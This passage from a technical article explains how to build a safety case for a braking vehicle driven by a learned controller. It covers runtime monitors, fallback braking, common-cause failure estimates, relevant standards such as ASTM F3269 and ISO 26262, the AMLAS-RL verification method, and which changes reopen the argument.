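where $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated range, and $\eta$ is the risk left over from the design-time proof. The gate adds nothing to this sum, so the designer can concentrate on the state estimate. That estimate has to be right in all its variables together. An estimator with a separate 95% range for each of 13 variables, and independent errors, has all 13 right only 51% of the time.

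### What has to pass between the layers

An alarm from the sensor check has to reach the decision module directly, because a crashed filter would block any alarm sent through it. The sensor check should also send an "all well" message every period, so that the module can treat a missing message as an alarm. The brakes can likewise be designed to need a steady signal to stay off, so that they come on if the decision module fails.

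Until the alarm arrives, the vehicle uses the shorter of its two distance readings. If it averaged them instead, a radar that suddenly read 4 m too long would make it overestimate the distance by 2 m, twice what G2 allows.

The filter can return a permitted command, a proof that none exists, an unresolved result, or nothing before the deadline. The last three lead to full braking. An unresolved or late result may clear up by itself, but after a proof of infeasibility, the vehicle should stay stopped until someone has found the cause. G4 rules infeasibility out, so such a proof means that at least one of G4's assumptions is false.

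The fallback must work without the component that has just failed. The module therefore brakes immediately on a sensor alarm, regardless of the measured distance. The fallback and the sensor check may still share a dependency, because anti-lock brakes use wheel-speed sensors and the check may use the same sensors to predict the next distance. A single wheel-sensor fault could then both raise the alarm and lengthen the stop.

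Information passing from the network to the gate also needs to be restricted. Wan and colleagues allow the gate to narrow its list of permitted commands in response to the network's suggestions. They warn against skipping the check when the network reports high confidence, because the gate would then never check a network that always reported high confidence.

### The effect of shared failures

Suppose the filter and the fallback each fail in one rescue out of a thousand, including failures of anything they rely on. If the failures are independent, both fail in one rescue out of a million, which is a hundredth of the rate the argument allows.

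Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable both layers, and that the rest are independent. With a failure probability $p$ for each layer, the chance that both fail is

$$P = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2$$

For $p = 10^{-3}$ and an illustrative $\beta$ of 5%, this gives $5 \times 10^{-5} + 9 \times 10^{-7}$, or about $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$. This is about fifty times the value for independent layers.

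| Share of failures with a common cause | Both layers fail, per rescue | Collisions per hour, at one rescue per thousand hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 1% | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 5% | $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10% | $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The vehicle meets its target at 5% and just misses it at 10%. A third layer with the same failure rate and common causes hardly helps, because weak brakes would make all three layers fail. At 5%, it lowers the failure probability only from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000.

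Measuring $\beta$ in service is nearly impossible. If $\beta$ is 5%, a shared failure would occur about once in 20,000 rescues, or once in twenty million hours of driving at one rescue per thousand hours. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, therefore includes a method that estimates $\beta$ by scoring a design on features such as the separation and diversity of its channels. The estimate depends on engineering judgement, so a safety case should also show how doubling $\beta$ would affect the top claim.

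Duplicating a layer does not remove its design faults. Running the same filter program on two processors protects the vehicle against a broken processor but not against a sign error in the program. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is systematic software faults, because every identical copy contains them. The established defence against such faults is design diversity.

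The network may share causes of failure with the layers around it, which can do even more damage. Suppose that in one rescue out of a hundred, the network needs help because low sun has hidden the obstacle from every sensor on the vehicle. The outer layers fail in all of those cases, so they fail in at least 1% of rescues, a hundred times too often, however well they perform in the other 99%.

### What the published documents ask for

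The closest published match to this architecture is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), also known as F3269-21. It covers uncrewed aircraft with an unassured component, which it calls the complex function. A learned policy is one example. Around it the standard places four components that need evidence of sufficient rigour:

- The input manager validates data and checks them for consistency, like the vehicle's sensor checks.
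- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour and decides which source should be in control.
- The switch passes on the output of that one source. Together with the monitor, it forms the decision module.
- The recovery function is the fallback controller.

This scheme has no separate component for a safety filter. A designer could either treat the filter as part of the complex function, probably without taking credit for it in the safety argument, or assure it as a recovery function.

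ASTM also distinguishes predefined bounds from the trigger threshold. The bounds mark where the system stops being safe, and any violation of them counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The trigger threshold lies inside the bounds and determines when the monitor switches. For the braking vehicle, the bound is contact with the obstacle, and the threshold is a reading of 14.5 m at 10 m/s.

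The standard's most useful idea for a safety case is coverage, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, based on the draft that went to ballot. At every operating point, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to develop it or forbid operation at that point.

On a wet road, where the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², the braking vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a fallback that waits for a reading of 14.5 m may act too late. To cover wet roads, the designer would have to move the switching point to 18.7 m and show that the tyres never deliver less than 3 m/s². Otherwise, the vehicle has to stay off wet roads.

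Nagarajan and colleagues state that the components surrounding the learned controller need the same assurance level as the function they constrain. If a failure of the controller's function would call for aviation's strictest level, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet that level. The published text requires the level that the aircraft's safety assessment dictates.

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An applicant complies by deriving specific requirements from it, putting them into the aircraft's specification and verifying them there. The standard leaves hardware and software integration to other processes, so a designer who follows it must still supply much of the evidence behind G5 and G8.

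ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers functional safety and AI more broadly. It discusses AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls. The braking vehicle belongs to the last group. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to build on it with requirements, guidance and worked examples, but it is still a draft, so a safety case can't yet claim compliance with it.

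Several documents apply to cars at once. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, and *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) names it as a standard that requires a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a function performing inadequately when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see an obstacle against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the assurance argument for the AI system. Yang and colleagues point to a legal requirement in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, to keep timestamped records of activations, overrides and changes of control.

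Grosvenor and colleagues report that guidance from the European and US aviation authorities places learned components inside a life cycle with independent verification. SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are developing a joint process standard with the same aim.

| Document | Status | Main use for the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published standard, written for uncrewed aircraft | A model for the monitor, switch and fallback |
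| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published report, guidance only | Conventional safety functions around a learned controller |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Draft | Possible future requirements |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Published standards | Faults, and inadequate performance without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published specification | The argument about the network |
| SAE and EUROCAE process standard | In development | None yet, as it concerns aircraft |

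None of these documents supplies the figures in the worked argument, so the manufacturer has to justify the 1 m error bound and the 5% estimate of shared failures.

### How to argue about the policy itself

G3 is the only claim in the worked argument that concerns the network's own behaviour. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, AMLAS-RL, for building such claims during development. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for other kinds of machine learning, and has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a requirement is not met.

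The main change is that the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of a fixed dataset, because a policy that learns by trial and error generates its data as it goes. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't get to see it.

Imrie and colleagues try the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle must succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

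| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, with probabilities from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy passed the developers' test but failed to meet two requirements when the verification team started it 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage to reconsider the plans for training and testing.

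The example supports the case for an independent team, but its pass criteria need improvement. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the true rate meets the required 60%. The drop to 57.6% in 250 trials could also be due to chance. The requirement is that every mission spend fewer than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and an average of 15.9 doesn't show that.

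*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) considers a harder case, a system that keeps learning in service. Its argument has four subclaims: that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, that it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it can't change safely, and that the fail-safe state is itself safe. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work.

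Bragg and Habli's fail-safe claims depend on the learning system detecting when it can no longer operate safely. This is a weak point because whatever makes the system's behaviour unsafe may also prevent it from detecting the problem. In the braking vehicle, separate components perform this check. Bragg and Habli also warn that excessive constraints can reduce safety, as would happen if the vehicle braked hard for every shadow on a busy road.

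AMLAS-RL is more useful for a policy that stays fixed after training, because it leads to specific tests for G3. It doesn't settle how to assure a policy that keeps learning on the road. The 3,000 hours behind G3 apply to a single version of the network, so a network that changes every night would never complete them.

### The share of hazards with an independent barrier

Yang and colleagues' measure of how much of a safety case still rests on the policy is a fraction of the critical hazards, those that the risk assessment judged intolerable:

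$$\text{Cov}_{\text{enf}} = \frac{\text{critical hazards with a barrier that works without the policy}}{\text{all critical hazards}}$$

Barriers include mechanical limits and independently enforced speed limits. Yang and colleagues do not intend the share as a certification threshold, and a single percentage can mislead. If nine out of ten hazards have a barrier but the tenth accounts for half the expected harm, the share is 90%, yet half the harm still depends on the network. If seven out of ten have a barrier but five of those barriers rely on the same lidar, a lidar fault cuts the share from 70% to 20%. Engineers could reveal this kind of dependence by also reporting the share with each common component removed in turn.

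The share also depends on how finely the team divides the hazards on its list. Suppose one of the seven hazards with a barrier is "hits an obstacle". Splitting it into walls, parked cars and fallen trees raises the share from 7 out of 10 to 9 out of 12 without making the machine any safer.

The braking vehicle scores 100% because its argument contains only one hazard. If the team allowed traffic and added a second hazard, a collision with a car close behind, the share would drop to 50%.

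### Three objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they may look for evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases on these grounds and argues that analysts should look for ways a system could be dangerous.

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many people believed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and this belief had undermined work on the safety case.

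A written argument gives critics something specific to attack, but this is a convincing defence of safety cases only if someone has the job of attacking the argument, as the verification team does in AMLAS-RL. Formal proofs need the same scrutiny. In Imrie and colleagues' model, state 2 stands for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but the printed safety formulas swap them. Read literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a slip in the text, since the reported results make sense only with the correct meanings, but the same slip in a real verification file could lead someone to approve a dangerous vehicle.

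Another objection is that safety cases often assume independence without showing it. This is easy to do in a GSN diagram, where two goals in separate boxes look independent even if both depend on the same brakes. Listing the components behind each claim reveals any that are shared. In the worked argument, G4 and G6 both depend on the brakes, and G2, G4 and the switching point in G6 all depend on the distance reading. Each shared component needs its own evidence or must be included in the estimate of $\beta$. The list makes the independence assumption visible, but it does not produce a reliable value for $\beta$.

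The objection about unspecified hazards is harder to answer. A filter enforces only the constraints someone has written down. A GSN example in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* includes the assumption that "All hazards have been identified", which no test can confirm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety cases to advanced AI models, works through two hazardous events and acknowledges that there are many others.

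Some layers help with hazards that nobody foresaw. The deadline monitor responds to any late command, whatever the cause, and the speed limiter makes most collisions less severe. A narrow operating area also makes unforeseen situations less likely. But these measures work only if the hazard has an effect that a layer can detect, or if lower speed reduces the harm. For example, full braking could throw a load off the vehicle's roof even if every layer worked as designed.

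### Which changes reopen the argument

Since each claim rests on a particular configuration, the team needs to know which claims a change affects.

| Change | Claims to check again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network retrained, same size | G3 | It may need rescuing more often |
| Larger network | G3, G5 | It also takes longer to compute |
| New lidar or lidar firmware | G2, G5, estimate of $\beta$ | Errors, delays and shared faults may change |
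| Different filter gain or margin | G4, G5, G6 | The filter may need more time or trigger the fallback |
| Heavier load, new tyres or new brakes | G4, G6 | The stopping distance may change |
| Operating-system update | G5, G8 | Programs may interrupt each other differently |
| New site with rain, slopes or traffic | All, starting with the hazard list | The stated context no longer applies |

Wan and colleagues set conditions for retraining the network without a new safety argument, including a bound that holds however badly the network behaves. G1 has no such bound because it relies on rescues being rare, so G3 must be argued again after every retraining.

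G3 can also become false without any change to the network. Suppose the vehicle needs a rescue once per 2,000 hours on open roads and once per 200 hours near parked cars. If it spends 10% of its driving time near parked cars, it needs 0.95 rescues per thousand hours and meets the limit. If a new delivery contract raises that share to 50%, it needs 2.75 and exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend recording the conditions the machine meets in operation and comparing their mix with the one in the original evaluation.

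For deliberate updates, Yang and colleagues propose a gradual release. The new version first runs without controlling the actuators, then controls a few machines or a restricted area. The team compares it with the old version in every kind of situation and extends or reverses the release according to thresholds set beforehand.

Gradual wear can invalidate the evidence without anyone approving a change. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a robot near people needs a separation of 1.90 m when it enters service. Its reaction time then grows by 60 ms, its braking weakens from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², and its position uncertainty increases by 10 cm, which together raise the required separation to 2.86 m. If a person is 2.0 m away, a monitor that still uses the original figure shows a margin of 10 cm, although the robot is 86 cm too close.

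Changes at the site may be outside the operator's control. Yang and colleagues describe a building in which the wireless network slows as more devices join it, the cleaning contractor switches to a product that affects the floor's grip, and a firmware update changes how the lift communicates with robots. An agreement to announce planned changes would cover only the lift update. Somebody has to measure network speed and floor grip regularly, so the safety case should state the acceptable range for each, who checks it, and how often.
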